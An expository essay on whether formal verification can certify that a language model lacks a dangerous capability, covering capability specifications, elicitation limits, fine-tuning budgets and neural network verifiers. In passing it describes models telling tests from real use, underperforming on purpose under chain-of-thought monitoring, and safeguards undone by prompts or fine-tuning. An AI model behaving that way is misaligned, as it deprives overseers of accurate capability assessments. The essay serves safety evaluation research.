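# Can formal verification certify that a language model lacks a capability?

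## Language models, specifications and proofs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a specification, which states precisely which inputs are covered and what must be true of the outputs. Engineers first used it on conventional software and hardware, mostly where a failure could cost lives, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks. Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents. What people most want to know about a powerful one is often whether it lacks a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a company's network on its own or helping a novice make a dangerous virus. Whether a proof could ever show this depends first on what kind of object a language model is.

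### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. Software splits the prompt (the text that a user supplies) into tokens. The model then computes, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" gets a high probability and almost every other token gets next to none. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a list of numbers, billions of them in a large model, which training adjusts and which stay fixed afterwards. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, …, xₙ for the tokens so far, the model computes

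$$p_\theta(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_n).$$

One run of the model yields one token. To get a whole answer, the surrounding software picks a token at random according to the probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until a marker for the end of the answer comes up. The probability of a complete answer y₁, …, yₘ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

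$$p_\theta(y_1, \ldots, y_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

An answer made of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Because the tokens are sampled, the same prompt can produce different answers. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* that this makes language models different from the image classifiers that most verification work had dealt with until then. The weights contain no randomness, so if the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

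What happens between the tokens and the probabilities is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The computer scientist Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, defines a neural network as a graph of operations on real numbers which together form a function from one list of numbers to another. His first example has a single input x and computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, 2x + 1),$$

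so that an input of 3 gives 7 and an input of −2 gives 0. The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Networks need steps of this sort because without them a stack of layers could compute nothing beyond weighted sums.

Most language models are transformers, and a transformer adds a few more parts. An embedding is a table that turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. Attention lets each position in the text draw on the earlier ones: it computes how relevant each earlier vector is and mixes in a weighted average of them, which is how "France" can affect the prediction that follows "is". Layer normalization rescales each vector to a standard average and spread, so that the numbers neither explode nor fade away over dozens of layers. At the end the model has a score zᵢ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function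 named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With only two tokens in the vocabulary, scores of 2 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, because an exponential is never zero. A model that samples from the full vocabulary therefore has some chance of writing any text, including correct instructions for a weapon. That chance may be extremely small, but a sensible claim that a model cannot do something has to allow for it.

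*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes language models as objects with fixed weights, a finite language and a finite amount of computation per token. If prompts have a maximum length, someone could in principle test every one. In practice, there are far too many. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just a hundred tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The system also stops being finite once developers connect the model to tools and an external memory through software known as a harness. The combination can in principle run any program that a computer can run. A proof that the model alone lacks a capability therefore doesn't establish that the model lacks it when it can use a computer.

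### What a specification states

The specifications that Albarghouthi considers all follow one pattern: if an input meets a certain condition, the network's output must meet another. One of his examples, from 2017 work by Katz and colleagues, concerns a network that steers an aircraft away from collisions. The network receives the distance to an intruding aircraft, the two aircraft's speeds, two angles and the previous action. It scores each possible manoeuvre, and the aircraft carries out the one with the lowest score. The specification requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's speed is at most 60. Roughly, the network should rate doing nothing as acceptable when the intruder is slow and far away.

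Infinitely many combinations of distance, speed and angle fit that description, and the specification applies to all of them. A single input that meets the first condition but breaks the second is enough to refute it, and is called a counterexample.

The aircraft specification leaves out most of what a good steering network should do, which is typical. Albarghouthi considers it unrealistic to prove a neural network fully correct, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in a picture or translate English into Hindi properly. People train networks for such tasks because they can't write the definition down. They can write down partial properties, but doing so takes knowledge of the field, and the properties may still miss cases. He is among those who think specification is harder than verification. Dangerous capabilities raise the same difficulty. A manoeuvre's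 score is a number that one can compare with 1,500, but "gives a novice real help with a virus" is not, so anyone who wants a proof has to find a precise condition to replace it.

### What a proof adds to a test

The abs function in the programming language Java, which drops the minus sign from a number, illustrates the difference between testing a specification and proving it. An obvious specification is that for every 32-bit integer, the result is not negative. There are 4,294,967,296 such integers. A tester who tries a million of them at random will almost certainly see every test pass and may well conclude that the function meets the specification.

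The specification is false. The integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest has no positive counterpart, and Java returns it unchanged, still negative. Only about one in 4,300 such test runs would include it. Someone trying to prove the specification would find the problem almost at once. If the input is zero or more, the function returns it unchanged, which satisfies the specification. If the input is negative, the function returns its opposite, which is positive as long as it fits into 32 bits, and for exactly one input it doesn't fit. If the specification excludes that input, these two short cases prove it for the remaining 4,294,967,295 integers without running the function.

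The same approach works where the inputs are infinite in number. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) writes the safety of a program P as

$$\mathsf{Safe}(P) := \forall x \, \forall s \, \neg \mathsf{Viol}(P, x, s),$$

or in words: for every input x and every number of steps s, P does not commit a violation on x at step s. A finite proof can establish this by induction on the number of steps. One shows that the program starts in a permitted state and that no single step leads out of the permitted states, and the rest follows for runs of any length. The idea is about as old as the computer. As Albarghouthi recounts, Alan Turing proved a program for factorials correct in 1949 by proving a small lemma about each instruction and then joining the lemmas together. Verifiers for neural networks proceed in a similar spirit, with the network's operations in place of instructions.

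A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, or to find an input that breaks it. It is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question it accepts. A verifier can have either quality without the other. For example, one that always answers "unknown" is sound but never settles a question. Many practical verifiers trade some completeness for speed, so they sometimes fail to prove true properties. Unsoundness is a much worse defect, because a property reported as proved may then be false.

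A successful verification produces a certificate, which is a guarantee with an exact scope: which model, which inputs, which property, and whether it is certain or holds at some confidence. For the Java function, the scope would be all 32-bit integers except the lowest, with certainty. Scope matters for language models because fine-tuning, which is further training after the main training, changes the weights and produces a different function that the old certificate doesn't cover. The deployed system may also differ from the one in the proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* notes that in security, a proof concerns a mathematical model of a system, and one needs separate grounds for believing that the deployed system matches it.

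The guarantees that are possible also depend on access to the model. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas a white-box method also uses its weights and internal values. Black-box testing can support a guarantee, at some confidence level, about prompts drawn at random. Proving something about every prompt in a large set requires a white-box method, because the outputs on tested prompts do not determine the outputs on the rest. However, Huang and colleagues judged in 2023 that language models had grown too large for white-box methods to work well in practice, and advised researchers to concentrate on black-box ones. If that judgement still holds, proving that a model lacks a capability requires the kind of access that is hardest to use.

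### Why anyone wants a proof of absence

A company that runs a model on its own computers can deal with a dangerous capability by filtering requests, watching for abuse, or withdrawing the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up these options. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that open-weight models cannot be closed again. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the safeguards away, so the developer is left mostly with arguing that the model cannot do the harmful thing, or that it can do no more than the models people already have.

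Release decisions do depend on arguments of this kind, and developers use tests as evidence for them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss for harm. It still scored, on the whole, below a model that OpenAI had already placed under its "High" risk threshold, which is partly why OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights that year. Under DeepSeek's policy of December 2026, an open release needs approval, which depends on how the model's capabilities compare with those of existing models, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026).

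A single success in testing shows that a model can do something. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, a search tool, a hundred attempts instead of one, or some fine-tuning on similar problems. Researchers call these ways of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's evaluation is a lower bound on the model's capability, because it measures what the developer's own prompts, tools and fine-tuning budget brought out, and an outsider with more computing power or a better harness may get further. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites results from the evaluation group METR in which, on certain tasks for AI agents, changes in elicitation affected performance much more than changes from one model version to the next.

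People who study evaluations don't dispute that tests can only set a lower bound on capability. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this a commonplace and quotes Barnett and Thiergart (2024) on "an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities". Yet *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers often declare a capability absent because a model failed at tasks that supposedly require it.

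Failed attempts to elicit a capability are some evidence that a model lacks it. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and a model that still falls short after that much effort provides stronger evidence than one that falls short on a handful of prompts. It is difficult to say how much stronger, and the tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. They also report that several companies, when testing in 2025 could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, released the models with additional safeguards, an option that is not available to a developer who publishes the weights.

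Formal verification looks attractive because specifications can express claims about every input and proofs, unlike tests, can establish them. A model can do a task if some input leads it to succeed, so showing that it cannot do the task means showing that every input leads it to fail. The question is whether anyone can prove that a given language model fails at a given task on every input in a stated set, with the set wide enough to matter to somebody deciding whether to release the model.

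## Stating that a capability is absent

Proving that a model fails at a task on every input in a set requires defining the task, the set and what counts as failure. The claim "this model cannot write working malware" leaves all three undefined. It doesn't specify how many attempts a user gets, what software the user connects to the model, or whether the user may retrain it. The table lists five ways to make such a claim precise, where ε is a small probability, such as one in a million. Claims lower in the table cover more of what a determined user might try.

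| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The model never produces a given text | Any chance of producing it, however small |
| On fixed tasks with a fixed prompt, it succeeds with probability at most ε | One task on which it does better |
| The same for every prompt up to n tokens long | One better prompt |
| The same for every tool, harness and number of attempts | One better harness, or more attempts |
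| The same after every change to the weights that costs at most B | One fine-tuning run within the budget |

### A text that the model never writes

The simplest claim names a text, such as a set of instructions for a weapon, and denies that the model ever produces it. For a model that samples from its full vocabulary, this is false whatever the text is, because softmax never gives a token a probability of zero (*Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls the resulting distribution "dense"). If each token in a text of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole text has a probability of

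$$0.5^{500} \approx 3 \times 10^{-151}.$$

Nobody will ever see the model write that text, yet the claim that it cannot is false.

The software that picks the tokens can make the claim true. Top-k sampling picks only from the k tokens with the highest scores, and *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) expresses this as a constraint that sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero. If k is 40, the system never produces a text that at some point needs the token in 41st place. But this guarantee depends on the sampler, and anyone with the weights can use a different one.

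The probability of a single text is a poor guide to capability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes a hypothetical model, UNIFORM, that ignores its prompt and picks each token at random, with equal probabilities. UNIFORM can produce any text that a language model can produce, but it has almost no capabilities. More commonly, a capable model gives each successful text a very low probability. A model that reliably explains how vaccines work may give each wording of the explanation a probability of 3 in 10¹⁵¹ or less, because there are so many good wordings. Capability depends on the total probability of all the texts that would count as a success.

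### A small probability of success

To define that total, one needs a success test, which is a computable rule that decides whether an output counts as success at a task. Let S(q, y) be 1 if the answer y succeeds at task q and 0 otherwise, and let x(q) be the prompt that presents the task. The probability of success is

$$P_\theta(q) = \sum_{y \,:\, S(q,y)=1} p_\theta(y \mid x(q)),$$

and the claim is that this is at most ε for every task on a fixed list. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) divides tasks in much the same way. A task counts as statistically impossible for a model if the probability of success is below a tiny ε, and as reliably solvable if it is above a higher threshold δ, with an uncertain region in between.

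*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead averages a model's score over many tasks and prompts, and counts a capability as present if the average stays well above a baseline. An average is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show whether a model's successes are concentrated in a few tasks, which matters for safety. A model that always solves one of a thousand tasks and never solves the others has the same average as a model that solves each task with probability 0.001. If that one task is dangerous, the first model is much worse to release.

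How small ε has to be depends on how often people can try. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that a single attempt can miss text a model has memorized. They gave the model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and checked whether it continued with the next 50. When the software always chose the most likely token, the first 36 tokens were right, but the correct next token was only the second most likely, so the test recorded a failure. With top-k sampling, the model produces the whole continuation with a probability of 16.2%. By the formula above, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 65% with six attempts and about 95% with seventeen.

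A one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt is less safe than it sounds, because a million attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Hayes and colleagues suggest setting the threshold ε according to how many queries an adversary can make, and point out that a company can enforce a limit on queries. Nobody can enforce a limit on published weights, so for those ε has to be far below one divided by the number of attempts a rich attacker could pay for. Repeated attempts help only people who can recognise a success. Checking a credit card number or a program that breaks into a computer is easy, but checking instructions for growing a virus may take weeks in a laboratory.

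Computing the 16.2% took a single run of the model, because only one text counted as a success. When a vast number of texts would count, nobody can add up their probabilities one by one.

We could infer little about other prompts even from an exact figure. *The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out of a model, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only through training. A claim about one fixed prompt isn't enough to determine whether a capability is latent or absent.

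### Every prompt

The next claim is that the probability of success is at most ε for every prompt of up to n tokens. This claim most resembles the specifications that verifiers handle, because it covers every input in a stated set. The set includes all role-play, worked examples, requests in other languages and tricks for getting round a model's refusals that fit in n tokens.

Unfortunately, it is false for almost any model worth verifying, and for an uninteresting reason. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a prompt that reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that answers 57 has followed an instruction, which is no evidence that it can add. Likewise, someone could paste instructions for a weapon into the prompt and ask the model to repeat them. Any model that can copy text thus breaks the claim for every task whose answer fits into the prompt. (For some common network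 designs there are even proofs that a suitable input can bring about any output at all, a property known as surjectivity.)

One way to repair the claim is to make the attacker choose the wording before learning which task will come up. Suppose the attacker writes a preamble s of at most n tokens, and a task q is then drawn at random from a distribution D. The claim becomes

$$\max_{|s| \le n} \; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\big[\Pr(\text{success on } q \mid s, q)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

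Telling the model to output 57 no longer helps much, because only 38 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 57. Even the most common sum, 109, accounts for just 90 pairs, or 1.1%. A model that can copy but not add could therefore meet the claim with ε a little above 1.1%, provided n is too small for a preamble listing all 8,100 sums.

This repair works for addition because there are many sums to draw from at random. Instructions for one weapon are a single task, so there is nothing to draw at random, and the repaired claim is no better than the original. The claim would have to exclude prompts that contain all or much of the answer. But a prompt can reveal half the answer through a hint or a well-informed question, and it is hard to see what computable rule would detect this. The relevant prompts are those that a person without the answer could write, which depends on what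 people know as well as on the text of the prompt.

A prompt can also supply a method instead of an answer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, prove that language models can run any algorithm if they can write without limit. Their proof uses a Lag system, a very simple computer that reads the symbols at the front of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a table of rules, and then moves along the string. One Lag system with 1,857 rules can imitate any other computer. The researchers found a prompt that made Llama 4 carry out all 1,857 rules correctly when it always took the most likely token. Checking the rules was enough because any computation by the system is a chain of such steps. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had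 earlier shown the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro with a system of 2,027 rules.

Lewandowski and colleagues also got the same result from untrained networks with random weights. They trained only a codebook, which translates the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the network and the network's outputs back into symbols. They conclude that when people fail to get some behaviour out of a language model, the fault in principle lies with the prompt.

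This conclusion is too broad for questions of safety. An untrained network contains no information about viruses, and it would run a program for designing one only if somebody already had the program. The "output 57" prompt is a smaller example of the same problem. The theorem does show, however, that the claim "No prompt makes this model compute X" is false for every computable X, unless the claim limits the length of the prompt, the number of steps and the ways in which the user may encode the problem.

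### Every tool and every harness

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that turns tokens into scores. They treat everything else people usually use with it, including the sampler, the prompt format and any surrounding software, as background conditions. They think most practitioners count a model as able to do something if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions. By that standard, saying that a model lacks an ability means claiming that it doesn't reliably succeed under any background conditions, including with software that nobody has written yet.

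Taken literally, that claim is false for every model, because a harness can contain a program that does the task and ignores the model. The same difficulty arises in less extreme, real cases. In an experiment in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a small 1.2-billion-parameter model worked inside a pipeline with pattern detection, a handmade collection of exploits and a tool that checks whether a program crashes. Together they found all nine security flaws that the researchers had planted. Without the handmade components, the model found no flaws that a crash confirmed, though it named the right line of source code for two. Whether "this model can find such flaws" is true therefore depends on which set-up is meant.

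A precise claim can avoid this by specifying the harness, including its tools and its limits on time and tokens. It could also compare the harness running the model with the same harness running a much weaker model, so that the claim is about what the model adds. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep to the specified harness, at least in part, but it has no such control once the weights are published.

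Narrow claims can be useful if another safeguard covers the rest. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities when it cannot use a chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The developer would then monitor the chain of thought to guard against dangerous capabilities that depend on it. Even this limited claim is hard to test. A model may write its reasoning in the answer, which makes it look more capable without a chain of thought than it is. It may also look less capable than it is, for instance because it is underperforming on purpose or because it would have done better with meaningless filler tokens that give it room to compute.

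### Every affordable change to the weights

A claim that a model with published weights lacks a capability has to cover what the model can do after fine-tuning. Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model, but they accept that if fine-tuning can produce a skill with very little computing power, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the programming model Codex, defines a model as capable of a task if, for example, someone can get it to do the task by fine-tuning on much less data than the original training used.

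Write C(θ, θ′) for the cost of turning the weights θ into θ′. The claim is then that

$$P_{\theta'}(q) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every task } q \text{ and every } \theta' \text{ with } C(\theta, \theta') \le B.$$

If B is unlimited, the claim is false for any architecture that can have the capability at all, because an attacker can ignore the weights and train from scratch. A true claim about such an architecture must therefore specify a finite budget. The budget need not exceed the cost of training from scratch, since an attacker who can spend more than that gains nothing from the published weights. To decide whether to release the weights, a developer needs to know how much money or effort they would save an attacker, compared with starting from nothing or from another public model.

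An attacker can supply the missing capability by changing the weights, just as a prompt can supply the answer. Someone who already has instructions for a weapon can fine-tune the model to recite them, and someone who has a capable model with the same architecture can copy its weights across. Neither costs much, so the budget must include the cost of obtaining the data or the other model. An attacker can also move the weights a long way for very little money, so proving the claim for all weights within some distance of the published ones is a poor substitute for a limit on cost, though it would be mathematically tidier.

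The size of the budget is a matter of judgement. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that Google DeepMind's tests for dangerous capabilities aim to find the score a model could reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated attacker would carry out. They admit that the score can always be improved, so there is "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. Testers could put in more effort than any attacker would, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and they leave the question open. An attacker's budget may also be the wrong measure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) observes that for misuse, only the capabilities that people can elicit matter, whereas an AI system acting on its own against its developers' wishes might use capabilities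 that no evaluator had discovered.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. It treats fine-tuning as evidence that the developer has elicited the model's abilities properly. It concedes that fine-tuning could still miss latent capabilities, but assumes without supporting evidence that it does not. A proof that no training within a given budget can elicit the capability could replace this assumption, but it would have to cover every training method that fits the budget, including those that nobody has invented.

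### What counts as success

Every candidate except the claim about a single text relies on the success test S. For some tasks, a program can easily apply this test. It can check a sorted list by confirming that the items are in order and that none is missing or new. It can check an addition modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113) by doing the calculation itself and comparing the results. For some very small networks, researchers have even proved that a skill with such a test is gone.

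The capability "gives useful help with a weapon" is hard to define precisely and hard to test. Shah and colleagues discuss a threshold at which a model can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the harm the amateur could cause. Someone has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which bioweapons are in scope, and nobody can run the real test, because it would involve amateurs building bioweapons. Harding and Sharadin call some capabilities "benchmark-resistant", meaning that no test fixed in advance suits them. Their examples include making new scientific discoveries, writing beautiful poetry and synthesising novel pathogens. The ability to synthesise novel pathogens is especially hard to test, because the test would be dangerous and few people are competent to judge the answers.

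Another language model could judge the answers. If the judge has fixed weights and always takes the most likely token, it is a computable test, so the specification would be exact. But the specification would be about the judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. In a second experiment in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a model acting as judge rated 40% of 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a researcher who read the flagged responses found no usable harmful content in any of them. A verifier working with that judge would keep reporting harmless answers as counterexamples. It would be worse if the judge missed a harmful answer, because the proof could then hold even though the model gives that answer.

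### Ability as success when trying

Definitions based on the probability of success are behavioural, because they depend only on a model's outputs. Harding and Sharadin prefer an account adapted from philosophers' work on human abilities. On this account, a model has a capability if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A model counts as trying to add if addition best explains its output. They suggest checking this by altering the prompt. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes. The model that was told to output 57 fails this check, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

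Harding and Sharadin's account handles refusals better than a behavioural definition with a fixed prompt. If developers train a model to refuse to write hate speech, its probability of success on ordinary requests drops to nearly zero, so it lacks the capability under the behavioural definition. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the model still has the capability but tries less often. This fits the fact that users can undo such training with clever prompts or a little fine-tuning.

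They raise a hard case against their own account. Suppose the training worked so well that no prompt ever led the model to try. Most people would say that the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. As a possible repair, they consider only actions that are practically available to the model, and measure availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out the action. This brings the account much closer to a behavioural definition that covers every prompt.

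The account suits safety least when a model has memorised its answers. Memorising which vases in a collection are fake doesn't give a person the ability to detect forgeries, and a model that recites answers from its training data likewise lacks the general capability. But a recited recipe for a weapon is as dangerous as one the model worked out. Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful capabilities, a single success may be cause for concern. A certificate meant to support a release should therefore use the behavioural definition, with as wide a range of prompts as possible. That is also the only one of the two definitions a verifier could use, because "is best explained by" is not a mathematical condition.

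### Whether a proxy task is enough

One response to the difficulty about success tests is to choose a different task. If any model that can do the dangerous task X must also be able to do a simpler task Y, and Y has a computable test, then a proof that a model cannot do Y would show that it cannot do X. Developers already reason like this informally. Shah and colleagues describe proxy tasks, such as a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen, and treat failure on them as evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* uses a similar link in the other direction when it defines a model as "capable" of X if the model solves a task Y that requires X.

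The reply solves the problem of writing the claim down. With four options per question, guessing gets 25% right, so a developer could try to prove that no preamble of up to n tokens lifts the score much above 25%. But the premise that X requires Y is an empirical claim about how people and models get things done, so even with a perfect proof about Y, the conclusion about X is only as reliable as that premise.

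The premise that X requires Y is also hardest to defend where the proof would be most useful. If Y is very basic, such as understanding a paragraph of instructions, then X almost certainly requires it, but any modern language model can do it, so there is no absence to prove. If Y is specialised enough for the model to fail, X can usually be done without the model doing Y, because the user may know the missing step, look it up or give the model a tool. For example, success at addition modulo 113 can be tested perfectly, but a model that can't do it may still give good advice on growing a virus.

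Cyberattacks are the most promising case because the computable test can closely match a real attack. A program can run an exploit and check whether the target crashes or reveals a password, so nobody has to define "useful help". However, a proof that a model cannot break into a particular set of programs does not show that it cannot break into others, and an attacker can choose a target outside that set.

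## How neural network verifiers work

No verifier can run a network on infinitely many inputs one at a time. It works with descriptions of whole sets of values, such as "this number lies between −2 and 2", and follows them through the network. A tiny network is enough to show how the main methods do this and where they lose accuracy. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each be anything from −1 to 1, and it computes

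$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b), \qquad a = x_1 + x_2, \quad b = x_1 - x_2.$$

The specification is that y is at most 2.5 for all of these inputs. This is true because the largest possible value of y is 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. But some methods cannot prove it, and others can prove it only by splitting the problem into cases.

### Limits computed layer by layer

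The methods that need the least computation use bound propagation, which computes limits that the network's values cannot exceed, one layer at a time. In the simplest form of bound propagation, the verifier keeps an interval for each value. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to show that y stays below 2.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

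Intervals don't record that a and b both depend on x₂. The sum a reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and b reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1, so interval arithmetic adds two worst cases that can't happen together.

CROWN, a method that Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, keeps more of the connection. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

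$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

For l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Using it for both ReLUs gives

$$y \;\le\; (0.5a + 1) + (0.5b + 1) \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The limit is better because x₂ cancels out, which is possible only because the verifier kept formulas instead of numbers. In a deeper network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. Setting each input to the right end of its range then gives the largest value of the resulting expression, so no search is needed. The computation is mostly matrix multiplications, which run fast on graphics chips. Zhang and colleagues also found suitable lines for smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, so the method isn't limited to ReLUs.

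The slope α of the lower line can be chosen freely, and the choice can greatly affect the bound. In the example, α = 0 gives the exact lower bound, y ≥ 0, while α = 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only that y ≥ −2. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training tunes a network's weights.

Zonotopes are another way to keep track of what values have in common. The verifier writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. Here a = e₁ + e₂ and b = e₁ − e₂. Each ReLU lies in the band between 0.5z and 0.5z + 1, so the verifier writes it as 0.5z + 0.5 plus half of a new unknown, and adding the two gives

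$$y = 1 + e_1 + 0.5\,e_3 + 0.5\,e_4.$$

So y lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches CROWN's, but the lower one is looser than the 0 that plain intervals gave. Both methods are sound, so a verifier can run both and keep the tighter limit on each side. The tools that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* include CORA and PyRAT, which rely on zonotopes.

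None of this proves that y is at most 2.5, even though it is. Tuning the upper lines doesn't help, because 0.5z + 1 is already the best straight line above a ReLU on that range. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLUs output 1, but the lines allow 1.5 each. An incomplete verifier in effect proves properties of a looser network that includes the real one's behaviour, and in that network y does reach 3.

### Solving the problem exactly

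Once the signs of a and b are known, the network has no bends left and is an ordinary linear formula:

$$y = \begin{cases} 2x_1 & \text{if } a \ge 0,\; b \ge 0 \\ x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } a \ge 0,\; b < 0 \\ x_1 - x_2 & \text{if } a < 0,\; b \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } a < 0,\; b < 0 \end{cases}$$

None of the four formulas can exceed 2, which proves the specification. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. The collision-avoidance networks in the earlier aircraft example have 300 ReLUs each, so a verifier that tried every combination would have to check about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

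Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed *Reluplex* to avoid most of that work. It is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. To prove that y is at most 2.5, the solver searches for a solution in which y is greater than 2.5. If there is none, the specification holds. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample.

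Reluplex builds on the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear conditions that starts from a trial solution and repairs violated conditions one at a time. Because a ReLU is not a linear condition, Katz and colleagues give each ReLU an input variable and an output variable, and temporarily allow their values to violate the ReLU relation.

An easier question is whether y can reach 1.5. In a simplified run, the solver starts with every variable at zero. Since y is too small, the solver raises the output of the first ReLU to 1.5. That ReLU now incorrectly outputs 1.5 for an input of 0, so the solver raises its input a to 1.5 by setting x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0.5. This makes b 0.5 while the second ReLU still outputs 0, so the solver raises that output to 0.5. Every condition now holds, with y = 2, and the solver has found a solution without considering any cases.

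When the target is 2.5, no series of repairs can succeed. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem in two, with the ReLU's input at least zero in one half and at most zero in the other. With enough splits, every remaining case is linear, and simplex can show that none has a solution. Reluplex also tightens the limits on each variable, which often settles the sign of a ReLU without a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Even so, the specification for distant, slow intruders took about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks on which Reluplex proved it, and the program ran out of time on four more. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

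Another way to get exact answers is to hand the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a switch d that is either 0 or 1. If r is the output of the first ReLU in the example, the conditions are

$$r \ge a, \qquad r \ge 0, \qquad r \le 2d, \qquad r \le a + 2(1 - d).$$

When d = 1, the conditions force r to equal a, and when d = 0, they force r to be zero. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the highest value the last two conditions allow for r is 0.5a + 1, the line that CROWN uses. The optimiser starts with the switches relaxed in this way and then fixes them at 0 or 1 as needed, so the exact and approximate methods are closely related.

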